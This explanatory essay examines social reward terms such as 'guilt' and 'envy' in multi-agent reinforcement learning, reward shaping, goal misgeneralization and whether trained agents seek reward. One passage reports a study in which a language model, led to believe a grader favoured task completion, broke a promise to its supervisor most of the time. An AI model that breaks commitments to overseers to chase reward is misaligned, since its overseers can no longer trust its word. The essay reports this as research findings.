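Not every added reward changes what an agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add rewards of a certain form without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. For each move, the agent then receives the extra reward

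F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

When these extra rewards are discounted and added up over T steps, every potential except the first and the last cancels out, leaving γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first state is the same whatever the agent does. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the last potential is multiplied by about 0.00004. The extra rewards therefore shift every policy's total by practically the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward may change the best policy.

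Suppose Φ were the number of clean squares in Cleanup's river. An agent would gain a little reward whenever a square became clean and lose it when waste came back. This could help the agent discover what cleaning does. But it would gain just as much from squares that others cleaned, and a selfish agent that did best by leaving the cleaning to others would still do so. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved that potential-based rewards also leave the Nash equilibria unchanged in games with several learners, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this.

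Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, an agent that receives such a reward makes exactly the same updates as an agent that receives no extra reward but starts with different estimates of what its actions are worth.

Social terms are not potential-based. If an agent gets ahead of its neighbours and then falls back level with them, potential-based rewards cancel over the round trip, apart from discounting. The "guilt" penalty cannot cancel, because it is never positive. In the earlier five-agent example, the penalty was 0.125 per step, so eight such steps would subtract as much reward as one apple gives. A share of a partner's reward does not cancel either, since each apple the partner eats adds to the total. Mohamed and colleagues say that adding their social terms to the reward is shaping but not potential-based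 shaping, because a social preference is meant to change which policies are optimal.

The theorem shows only that such a term may change the best policy. Whether it does depends on the game and the weight. The 2018 inequity-aversion study's guilt weight of 0.05 is too small to change the best policy in the one-shot dilemma above, where the minimum is 0.4. In a game of many steps, however, the penalty recurs. If an agent eats an apple while nobody else eats, and its lead fades by a tenth at each step, the penalties add up to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, or half the apple's value.

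### "Guilt" in Cleanup and "envy" in Harvest

In the 2018 experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the effect of a term depended heavily on the game. In Cleanup, groups of five "guilty" agents earned far more in total than groups with no social term, without needing fines. "Envy" brought no such improvement. In Harvest, giving all five agents "guilt" only slightly increased total reward, the number of apples eaten and how long the apples lasted. "Envy" helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it.

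Hughes and colleagues attribute the contrast to what an agent can do about each penalty. In Cleanup, a "guilty" agent can shrink its lead by cleaning, which makes apples grow for others to eat. In Harvest, it can only hold back from eating. Who is ahead in Harvest also depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly, so "guilt" is an unreliable signal of overharvesting. Fines work better there because agents can fine another agent just as it takes too much. In Cleanup, fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

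A simplified calculation in the paper's supplement gives another reason. Suppose cooperation yields c in the short run and defection yields a larger amount, d. If a fraction f of a large group cooperates, a defector gets f × (d − c) more than the average. A guilt weight of β then reduces the defector's payoff to d − β × f × (d − c), which is less than c once f exceeds 1/β. If β were 2, for example, cooperation would be the better short-run choice only when more than half the group cooperated. As in the one-shot dilemma, "guilt" can only sustain cooperation that already exists.

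According to Hughes and colleagues, several agents in Cleanup cooperate early in training, which gives "guilty" agents others to cooperate with. This makes sense, since no agent can eat until some agent has cleaned. "Envy" can take hold in Harvest because agents there learn to defect first, so there is defection to punish. Because guilty agents need others to cooperate, they are also easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup succeeded only when they made up a large proportion of the group.

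The "envious" agent in Harvest preserved the apples by fining other agents, but the group lost 51 points with each fine, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed a huge part of what the group gained, and they compare this with laboratory games in which people also punish despite large losses. The other four agents had no social term. Their rewards came only from apples and fines, and they learned restraint because it kept them from being hit by the beam that imposed the fines. Someone watching the group might still credit all five agents with a sense of fairness.

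In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues rebuilt the inequity-averse agent with a different learning algorithm. The table shows total reward in their version of Cleanup for three group sizes, averaged over eight training runs, with 95 per cent intervals where they report them.

| Agents in the group | No social term | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 |
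| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 |

The 2018 result holds for groups of three and five agents, but there is no clear gain with seven. The weight of the penalty for being ahead also matters. When Mohamed and colleagues made it strong in groups of five, the agents stopped eating.

In Commons Harvest, fines gave the inequity-averse agents a negative average total, with an interval of ±4,576, so the runs must have differed enormously. This shows that fines can become much more wasteful, though it was not a repeat of the 2018 test with one "envious" agent among five, since all seven agents had the term.

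### What happens when the penalty comes late

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a reward. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest loses apples that would have grown there over hundreds of steps. With γ at 0.99, an apple 300 steps away counts for only about 0.05 of an apple now. By then the agent and each of its neighbours have taken 300 other actions. A penalty for being ahead, or a fine from an "envious" neighbour, can arrive almost at once, which Hughes and colleagues call an "early warning system".

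To test the idea, they delayed the same kind of penalty. Delayed "guilt" no longer raised the group's total reward in Cleanup, and delayed "envy" no longer increased the number of apples eaten in Harvest. They conclude that an important function of inequity aversion is to improve credit assignment.

The learning algorithm helps explain the result. It evaluates an action by the rewards over the next few steps, plus the network's estimate of the rewards after that. A penalty that arrives after those steps can affect the action's evaluation only through the estimate, but it also counts against whatever the agent is doing when it arrives. An agent that took too many apples and then went to clean the river might be penalized for cleaning.

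The test is good evidence that the penalty has to come soon, but it doesn't show that any penalty would work if it did. Hughes and colleagues changed only when the agents received the penalty, and both versions compared the agent's rewards with those of others. Even an agent with a perfect copy of a human dislike of unfairness might fail to learn from it if the dislike always registered too late. Delay can also weaken a penalty. With γ at 0.99, a penalty delayed by 100 steps would keep 37 per cent of its weight in the agent's total, so a smaller penalty could explain some of the lost benefit.

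Early feedback cannot be the whole explanation. A selfish agent with perfect credit assignment, able to link every action to its distant results, would still learn to stay among the apples if enough others cleaned the river, because free-riding earns more reward in Cleanup. Learning faster about its own interests would make it a more efficient free-rider. The penalty leads to cleaning because it comes early and also depends on what the other agents have.

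A small game in the supplement removes the credit-assignment problem almost entirely. Two agents are in separate rooms, and all the apples start in one of them. The agent in that room can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the other room. Pressing never brings it more apples later, so there is no delayed benefit for the penalty to signal. The agents without a social term kept their apples, as a selfish player would. "Guilty" agents pressed the button significantly more often, although this could only reduce their extrinsic reward. In this game, "guilt" works by changing what the agent gains from an outcome.

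### Controls that could separate the explanations

Several control experiments could show how much of the cooperation depends on a term's social content rather than its usefulness as a training signal.

| Control | What the agents receive | What it would mean if they still cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social penalty with the same timing | Penalties of similar size at similar moments, calculated without anyone else's rewards | Comparison with others is unnecessary |
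| Shuffled partner rewards | The usual penalty, calculated from the rewards of agents in a different run | The penalty need not reflect how the actual partners are doing |
| Group reward | The total reward of the group, with no comparison between members | Benefit to others may matter, but aversion to inequality is unnecessary |
| Mixed population | The usual term for some agents and no term for the rest | Agents without the term have another reason to cooperate, such as fines |

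Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Mohamed and colleagues report a non-social penalty with the same timing. A designer could create one by penalizing an agent as if the others always had nothing. The penalty would still come soon after the agent ate, but it would not depend on how much the others had eaten.

The closest experiment is the control in Commons Harvest in which Mohamed and colleagues only rescaled each agent's own reward. This raised the group's total and led the agents to eat their apples later, at step 108 on average instead of step 46. The poorest agent also earned more than under any social term. So a change unrelated to other agents can produce some of the restraint that an observer might attribute to consideration. Rescaling does not explain all of the restraint, however, because agents with a benevolent or SVO term based on the others' true rewards earned more than twice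 as much as the control agents.

Shuffling partner rewards would require some care, because those rewards are informative about the river as well as about the partners' welfare. If the others are eating well, the river is probably clean. A fair test with the 2018 agents would let them keep observing everyone's true running reward and shuffle only the rewards that enter the penalty. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Mohamed and colleagues report such a test.

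One result from the 2026 study suggests that the comparison has to be accurate. When agents could see only a small part of the map, the look-ahead failed even with true rewards. Inequity-averse agents earned 573 in Cleanup without it and nothing with it. They were still penalized promptly, but for gaps that did not exist. This evidence is only indirect, because the error differs from shuffling and the two groups of agents had different settings.

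Hughes and colleagues rejected a group reward as a baseline because they thought it assumes the individual altruism they wanted to explain. They also point out that it rewards agents for things they had no part in, which can make them lazy. But they did use a small group reward to produce cooperators when they checked that Cleanup was a dilemma.

Roesch and colleagues later trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest on their own reward plus 100 times the group's total. An agent's own apple then counts for 101 and anyone else's for 100, which is practically a group reward. The group's total rose noticeably in both games over five training runs. But the added term also made the rewards at least a hundred times larger, and they report no run that enlarged the rewards without adding the group's total. The results from Commons Harvest suggest that such a run would be worthwhile.

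Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent term is also close to a group reward, since it doesn't compare agents. In Cleanup, it produced a much higher total reward than inequity aversion, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents can therefore solve the public problem in Cleanup without aversion to inequality, and in a way few people would call fair.

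Of the possible controls, Hughes and colleagues came closest to fully running the one with mixed populations. Their group with one "envious" agent shows that agents without a social term may cooperate because another agent has one. They also found that "guilty" agents must be numerous in Cleanup, so having the term is not enough to make an agent cooperate.

### Early warnings in people

Even if "guilt" helps agents mainly by arriving early, it could still resemble human guilt, because human emotions may help people in the same way. Animals also find it hard to connect what they do with consequences that come much later, as Hughes and colleagues note. A person who lets a friend down may lose the friendship months later, after many other things have happened, but the guilt often comes the same day. This early warning would help preserve the friendship, as guilt does on the psychological account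 that Battigalli and Dufwenberg start from. Nobody concludes from this that people's guilt isn't genuine, so a role in credit assignment isn't by itself evidence that the agent's "guilt" is unlike a person's.

These terms turn a later problem into an immediate penalty, but that is weak evidence that the agents have a human motive such as guilt. A parking fine does the same thing and has little else in common with guilt.

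The delay test points to a difference between these agents and people. People can feel guilty on Thursday about something they did on Monday and still learn from it, because they remember the act and know the guilt is about it. The penalty in the 2018 agents is only a number, with no record of the act that led to it. An agent that stored such a record might also learn from a late penalty, which would make its "guilt" more like a person's.

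## Is the motive in the reward function or in the trained network?

The "guilt" penalty in the 2018 inequity-aversion study affects agents only during training, when a program uses it to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine what an agent's neural network does. Researchers can then freeze the weights and let the agent play without calculating the penalty, because the network alone turns each observation into an action. If the agent then walks to the river and cleans it, "guilt" could mean the formula that trained it or something in the network that now causes the cleaning. Either could resemble human guilt even if the other doesn't.

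### What training leaves behind

Most agents with social terms learn by a version of policy gradient. After an action, the training program estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. It then changes the weights to make the action more likely in similar situations if things went better, or less likely if they went worse. The reward affects only the direction and size of the change.

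Suppose a "guilty" agent happens to clean the river and its penalty shrinks faster than expected. The program then makes cleaning more likely when the agent next receives a similar observation. Very different networks would be consistent with this change. One might clean when it estimates that the others have fallen far behind, while another might clean in response to patches of waste close to the agent. If both clean at the same moments, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the first over the second.

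A frozen network's inputs also affect what it can compute. Mohamed and colleagues give each policy only its own observation, so anything resembling concern for others would have to be computed from the picture of the map. The 2018 agents also observe everyone's running reward, which is enough to compute who is behind, though a network may not use it. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) feeds each agent's latest social reward back into its network as an input, so those agents still receive that signal after their weights are frozen and learning stops.

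### Does a trained agent seek its reward?

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that an agent trained by policy gradient will seek the reward it was trained on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the point that a model can reliably act in ways that bring high reward without representing reward at all. If he is right, the motive need not survive training, and an agent trained with a "guilt" penalty may not act in order to avoid guilt.

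Turner's argument starts from the premise that a reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Those computations did not involve the button, so the presses did not strengthen any tendency to seek it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it.

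Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward, which here includes rubbish ending up in the bin. In Cleanup, the penalty would likewise strengthen whatever led the agent to clean, which need not include a tendency to avoid the penalty itself.

The argument has limits, and people dispute where they lie. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target*, an online discussion, mentions the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans by looking ahead through possible moves and picking the one with the highest predicted reward. It uses its reward function every time it acts, so a "guilt" term in that function would directly affect its choices. A reply adds that even policy-gradient training can produce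 a network that internally runs a second, model-based reinforcement learning process. Such an inner learner would need a memory and its latest rewards as inputs. Wang and colleagues' agents have both, but Mohamed and colleagues' policies receive no rewards as inputs.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether language models act on beliefs about reward. They further trained two copies of a model on invented documents about a grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. One copy's documents described the grader as rewarding task completion above honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The difference between the copies' choices shows how far beliefs about reward control that decision.

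The model was OpenAI's o3, tested at two points in a training run without safety training. At the later point, it broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents favoured task completion and 9 per cent of the time when they favoured honesty. At the earlier point, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to what it believed would earn reward, so Turner's conclusion does not hold for every trained network. He has since conceded that he had not allowed for language models, which can already reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

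An agent in Cleanup has no such head start. *Physics of RL: Toy Scaling Laws for the Emergence of Reward* presents a mathematical model of when reasoning about reward becomes dominant during training. In one version of the model, this reasoning carries over between tasks, while task-specific skills do not. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training tasks must be for it to become dominant. An agent that begins with random weights and plays a single apple game is a poor candidate, because the reasoning is rare at the start and the training has no variety of tasks. The model is untested, but it is consistent with Turner's claim that an agent can earn high reward without seeking it. At the extreme, the agent could memorise a good action for every situation.

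### Agents that learned a different goal

Experiments have shown that agents can learn a goal other than the one in the reward function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

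The reward function was correct throughout, and nobody watching the agents in training could have seen a problem. In another game, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because they had learned to look for yellow things.

A third game is closer to Cleanup because it involves an act that is useful only as a means. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key was always useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to pick up every key, although half of them were useless. An agent that has learned to clean because cleaning reduces a penalty could go on cleaning after it stops reducing the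 penalty.

Parts of one agent can learn different goals. In CoinRun, the network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest at the wall where levels end, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent guided by the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. This matters for anyone who looks for "guilt" inside a network, because a critic trained with the penalty will probably learn to predict it, while the policy may still be following something simpler.

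Langosco and colleagues found that varying the training even slightly, by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels, made agents pursue it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why a few levels that separate the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough to teach an agent the right one. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per level, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1 per cent of levels. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, which training may never correct. In their three maze games, ordinary training needed such levels to make up between about 1 and 10 per cent of the total.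 A method that keeps returning to levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score did better. Given the exact best score, the most flexible version of this method worked even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. When the best score had to be estimated, the method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

In Cleanup, training can distinguish between some possible goals but not others. A "guilty" agent is sometimes ahead and sometimes behind, and cleaning reduces its penalty only when it is ahead, so it could learn to clean mainly at those times. But cleaning a dirty river always helps apples grow, and the others can always eat them, so no episode distinguishes a goal of clean water from a goal of food for the others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, which may be clean water because waste is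 visible on the screen.

### Changing who benefits

Researchers could test a helpful agent as Langosco and colleagues tested theirs, by freezing its policy and separating the helpful act from its usual effect. They could use the two-room game from the 2018 study, in which a button sends apples to the partner. They would train "guilty" agents until they press the button reliably, freeze them, record how often they press it in the usual game, and then change who benefits from pressing it.

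| Change to the game | Policy that has only learned to press | Policy that avoids being ahead | Policy that aims to feed the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is absent | Presses | Does not press | Does not press |
| The partner already has more than the agent | Presses | Does not press | May press |
| The button destroys the apples | Presses | May press | Does not press |

The third change is informative because an agent can also reduce the 2018 penalty by having less. An agent that had learned exactly what its reward function contains might therefore destroy its own apples. An agent that did not destroy its own apples, but still sent some to a hungry partner, would have learned something more like concern for others than the formula it was trained on.

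The test means little unless the agent can notice the change. A person who did not know that the button destroyed apples would also keep pressing it. The agent could learn this by watching what happens, but only if it has a memory and has learned to use it. Changes to how much the partner has are easier to test, since the 2018 agents observe running rewards and would have seen them vary in training. An unfamiliar scene could also confuse the agent, so researchers would need to check that it still finds and eats apples competently.

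If all the agents pressed the button whether or not it helped anyone, researchers could train a second group in games where the button sometimes helps nobody, then test that group on a change to the game that it had not seen in training. Good results would show that this kind of agent can learn to respond to who benefits, but not that the original agents had.

### Drives and learned wants

People also have something that trains them and something that results from the training, and both differ from what evolution selected for. Biologists distinguish a trait's evolutionary function from its immediate cause. The function of liking sweet things is to get energy, since ancestors who liked them got more of it. The immediate cause is a response in the tongue and brain, which is why a sugar-free drink can still taste sweet. Someone can enjoy the drink without wanting energy or knowing that the preference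 evolved.

The same distinction applies to social behaviour. Guilt may have evolved because it preserved useful relationships, but a person who feels guilty about forgetting a friend's birthday is usually thinking about the friend, not about how useful the friendship is. Langosco and colleagues compare their results to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants.

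Innate drives link evolution to what a person wants. Babies don't have to learn to like sweetness and warmth, dislike pain, or respond to faces and voices. These responses help train a person's wants during life. A child who shares a toy and gets a smile may begin to share for the smile, and later come to want the other child to be happy. By adulthood, people want many things that no innate drive could have specified, such as a fair tax system.

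People's innate drives keep operating alongside the wants they have learned. An adult who is generous to a friend can still be hurt by the friend's coldness, and may become less generous as a result. A frozen agent, by contrast, has only what it learned, unless its designers keep supplying the reward signal.

The closest human counterpart to the 2018 "guilt" penalty is an innate drive, because the penalty comes from outside the policy, is the same in every episode and trains behaviour. An adult's guilt about a particular friend also depends on a lifetime of learning, so its counterpart in the agent, if there is one, would be in the trained network. Even if the penalty formula copied a human drive perfectly, that would show only that the agent had learned from something human-like.

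### Evolving the social term

Human drives evolved, but Hughes and colleagues took their formula from economics and searched for weights that worked. Wang and colleagues let a simulated evolution find the social term instead. Their experiment used groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest and ran on two timescales:

1. The program drew five policies from a population of 50 and put them in a game for 1,000 steps. It ran 500 such games in parallel.
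2. For each player, it kept a running reward, as in the 2018 study. An apple counted for half as much after about 27 steps.
3. A small reward network turned the five running rewards into a single number, which the program added to the player's own reward.
4. Reinforcement learning trained each policy on this combined reward.
5. Over a much longer period, evolution copied the more successful reward networks and made small random changes to their weights.

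The reward network calculates

u = v₁ × max(w₁ · f + b₁, 0) + v₂ × max(w₂ · f + b₂, 0)

where f is the list of running rewards, with the player's own in first place. Each w is a list of five weights, and w · f means multiplying each running reward by its weight and adding up the results. The network has only 14 adjustable numbers in all. Evolution judged success by apples and fines alone and left out u, so a reward network could not succeed just by giving its owner a large bonus.

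At first, every agent had its own reward network and played with randomly chosen partners. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, whose groups ended with a total of 0. In Harvest, their groups' totals were only moderately above the 400 that groups get if everyone eats as fast as possible.

Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 10 apples by cleaning and each of its four partners gains 10. Under random matching, cleaners and free-riders receive the same help from others on average, so cleaners end up 10 apples behind on average. If a random change to an agent's reward network leads the agent to clean, evolution will tend to remove that change, even though the group gains.

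Wang and colleagues tried two solutions. One was assortative matching, in which the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it classed agents as cooperative if they had earned less than their group's average. In the example, five cleaners grouped together would get 30 each and five free-riders grouped together would get nothing, so evolution would now favour cleaning.

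The other solution gave all five players in a game the same reward network and judged that network by the group's total. In the example, a network that led everyone to clean would score 150, and one that led nobody to clean would score 0. Each policy still competed on its own earnings, and matching stayed random.

| Matching | Reward network | How evolution judged the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
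| Random | None | – | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | – | Same as random matching without a network |
| Assortative | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high in both games |
| Random | Shared by the group | The group's total return | As high as with assortative matching |

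The third row shows that grouping cooperators together was not enough without a reward that depended on others, because reinforcement learning kept training the policies to act in their own interest. Groups with a shared reward network did as well as groups with the 2018 inequity-aversion terms, although nobody had designed the evolutionary search to find guilt or envy.

The evolved network probably did not penalise agents for being ahead. To do that, it would have to subtract other agents' rewards from the agent's own, which requires weights of opposite signs in the same list. Wang and colleagues found that the weights on the running rewards tended to be positive, so the network mostly added rewards together. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, was close to zero, and they conclude that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Such an agent is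 closer to Peysakhovich and Lerer's "prosocial" agents than to "guilty" ones.

In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. A network like this can reward eating by the group up to a certain level and penalise it beyond that. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep other agents from taking too many apples.

### How close is this to an instinct?

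The evolved network resembles an innate drive. Selection shaped it over a long period, and it trained behaviour over a shorter one. Its evolutionary function also differs from the immediate cause of behaviour. Shared networks spread because they raised the group's return over whole episodes, but an agent received only a number based on recent rewards. Wang and colleagues think this number helped because it gave agents an early signal of a distant consequence, as Hughes and colleagues had argued for inequity aversion.

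However, the designers supplied much of what evolution would otherwise have had to discover. They gave the network every player's exact rewards and marked which were its own, so evolution only had to find how to use them. A human drive to care for others depends on detecting how they are doing, for example from a cry or a facial expression, and building that detector is a large part of the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed perfect knowledge of others' rewards, and suggest replacing it with a noisier signal such as a smile or frown.

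The designers also decided what counted as success. Cooperation evolved with shared networks after the designers set selection to favor the group's total, and assortative matching relied on an accurate measure of cooperativeness that they supplied. The experiment therefore shows that social rewards can evolve under these conditions, but it doesn't show that human ancestors lived under similar ones. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a human cultural norm, which can spread independently of how well any individual does. Such a norm is different from an instinct carried in each person's genes.

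Children inherit their parents' drives but have to learn most of their wants for themselves. In the simulation, when evolution copied a successful policy, the copy kept everything the original had learned, so a new agent could start with a habit of cleaning that its own reward network had never trained. This makes it harder to say how much of the agent's behaviour the evolved reward explains.

Because these agents receive their latest social reward as an input, researchers could also test whether it still guides them after training. They would freeze the policies and replace that input with values recorded in a different game, which would be typical of its usual values but unrelated to the current partners. If the agents cleaned at the wrong times or stopped cleaning, the signal would still be affecting their behavior, as a drive does in an adult. If they cleaned as before, the policy would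 have learned to clean without using the signal.

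## Does matching human choices reveal a shared motive?

Another way to study an agent's motives is to put people and agents in the same game and compare what they do. But several motives can lead to the same choices, so agents may clean the river as people do, or be as careful as people with a partner's money, without sharing people's motives.

### Four reasons to clean a river

Suppose a player in Cleanup spends 80 steps of every game cleaning the river. She may be returning a favour, because the others cleaned earlier. She may fear that they will fine her if she only eats apples. She may want them to think well of her, or she may want them to have apples. As long as the others clean, can fine her, can see her and benefit from her work, all four motives would lead her to clean for the same 80 steps.

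Several motives would lead to the same behaviour, a problem called underdetermination. Watching her for another hundred games would make it easier to predict that she will clean in the next one, but would not show which motive she has. The motives would lead her to act differently only if something changed, such as whether the others can see her.

Researchers can check this worry with agents, because the agents' designers know which reward term they used. In their 2025 study of reputation, Hughes and colleagues list several terms that have led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. These include inequity aversion, Social Value Orientation, a term that encourages an agent to be as "nice" as the others have been, and a term that rewards an agent for having a large effect on what the others do next. The last of these doesn't depend on whether anyone else eats. An observer who knew only that the agents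 kept the river clean could not tell which term they had been trained with.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and it runs into a mathematical version of the same problem. In the simplest example, the reward is zero for everything. Every policy is then equally good, so this reward fits any behaviour.

Ng and colleagues' theorem on reward shaping provides less trivial examples of different rewards that produce the same behavior. It shows that a designer can add potential-based rewards without changing the best policy, so an observer who sees only that policy cannot tell whether the agent receives them. An agent in Cleanup could gain about 0.5 whenever it enters the river and lose 0.5 whenever it leaves, and its best policy would be the same, so its trips there don't reveal whether arriving is rewarding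 in itself.

Both examples assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, even more motives could explain the same choices. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked what an observer can recover when agents may also care about one another. In their model, agent i in a group of n receives

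Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ rₖ

where r is what each agent gets from its own actions and the sum runs over the other agents. The altruism level λᵢ is 0 for a selfish agent, positive for one that values the others' rewards and negative for a spiteful one. The observer sees only what the agents do, and has to estimate both r and λ.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer who watches only one group can recover the agents' own rewards only up to potential-based shaping, even if the observer already knows every λ. But an observer who sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups can recover every λ exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant.

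Observing someone with a second partner helps to identify their motive. Suppose a chef keeps passing tomatoes to a colleague who loves to cook. She may enjoy passing tomatoes, or she may value her colleague's enjoyment. If she still passes them to someone who doesn't enjoy cooking, the first explanation looks better. An observer who misjudges her altruism can always explain her behaviour with one partner by adjusting the assumptions about her own tastes, but those assumptions will usually fail to explain her behaviour with the second.

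Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. They scaled the errors so that random guessing would have an error of 1. Their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 using data from several groups, compared with 0.352 using the same amount of data from one group. Another method's error fell only from 0.059 to 0.040, so the benefit of using several groups depends on the method.

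They also simulated a kitchen with three mildly spiteful chefs and used the estimated rewards to build a new partner with any chosen level of altruism. With their best method, partners set to high altruism helped the other chef. An earlier method, which learned from a single pair of chefs, misjudged what the chefs wanted, so its partner pursued the wrong things. Raising that partner's altruism did not make the other chef better off and sometimes made things worse.

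These results rest on strong assumptions:

- Each agent's reward has exactly the form above.
- The agents know one another's rewards.
- An agent has the same altruism level towards everyone.
- In the proof, the agents have settled into an equilibrium in which each chooses better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness. The best method drops this requirement but still expects the agents to act nearly optimally.

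The third assumption excludes reciprocity, since someone who returns favours treats a generous partner differently from a mean one. The simulated agents were also built to meet the first three assumptions, so the tests show how well the methods work when the model is true, but not that people fit it.

Even if λ is accurate, it measures only how far an agent acts as though the others' rewards count, not its motive for doing so. A player who feeds the others because hungry players fine her may act as though their meals matter to her. An observer using a model that doesn't account for her fear of fines could easily record her behavior as altruism.

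### Calibrating guilt from people's happiness

Mehta and Shah compared agents with people directly, and report that agents trained with their calibrated "guilt" penalty chose much as people do.

The human data come from Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. Forty people in a first study and 44 in a second, which took place in a brain scanner, chose repeatedly between a safe amount of money and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of a high or a low payment. There were three conditions:

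- In Solo, the participant chose and only the participant was paid.
- In Social, the participant chose for both people.
- In Partner, the partner appeared to choose for both, though a simple program made the choices.

When someone chose the lottery for both people, each had a separate draw, so one could win while the other lost. Participants rated their happiness every two trials. If the partner had just received the low payment, participants were less happy when they had chosen the lottery themselves than when the partner seemed to have chosen it. This difference appeared in both studies, and Gädeke and colleagues interpret it as guilt.

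Mehta and Shah used the scanner data to estimate how much a partner's bad result lowered happiness in the Partner and Social conditions, and took the difference, 1.118, as their guilt weight. Its standard error is 7.39 and its p-value is 0.44, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about −13 to 16. A negative weight would reward an agent for choices that gave its partner a bad result. Gädeke and colleagues found clear evidence of the effect with a different analysis, but this estimate of its size is imprecise.

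The units are also a problem. The estimate is 1.118 points of happiness for each bad result, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the agents' reward, the same number multiplies the amount by which the partner's payment fell short. If participants had given equivalent ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, the estimate would have been about 0.11, and the agents would have had a tenth of the guilt. Mehta and Shah give no conversion between happiness and payments, so it's unclear why 1.118 should be the human amount of guilt in their simulation.

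Their simulated game has two agents who take turns to decide over 20 rounds. Each agent observes four numbers: the safe payment, the lottery's high and low payments, and whether it is the one deciding. The deciding agent's reward, apart from a constant that rescales it, is

own payment − w × (partner's shortfall, if the agent chose the lottery)

The shortfall is how far the partner's payment falls below the lottery's average, or zero if it doesn't fall below. Unlike the 2018 "guilt" penalty, this penalty depends on responsibility, because it applies only to the agent that chose the lottery.

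Mehta and Shah trained agents with four values of w, using a single random seed, and compared how often the agents chose the safe payment with how often people did in the Social condition. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The table also includes the divergence for a fair coin, calculated with the same formula.

| Who chose | Safe choices | KL divergence from people |
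|---|---|---|
| Agents, w = 0 | 10.1% | 0.4717 |
| Agents, w = 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.3097 |
| Agents, w = 1 | 39.8% | 0.0153 |
| Agents, w = 1.118 | 45.9% | 0.0012 |
| A fair coin | 50% | 0.0005 |
| People | 48.4% | – |

The coin matches people better than the calibrated agents do. The measure depends only on the overall share of safe choices, so it doesn't show whether agents and people turn down the same lotteries. In the human studies, people became more likely to choose the lottery as its average payment rose relative to the safe payment, which a coin would not do. Comparing how agents and people respond to the gap between the two payments would have been a harder test.

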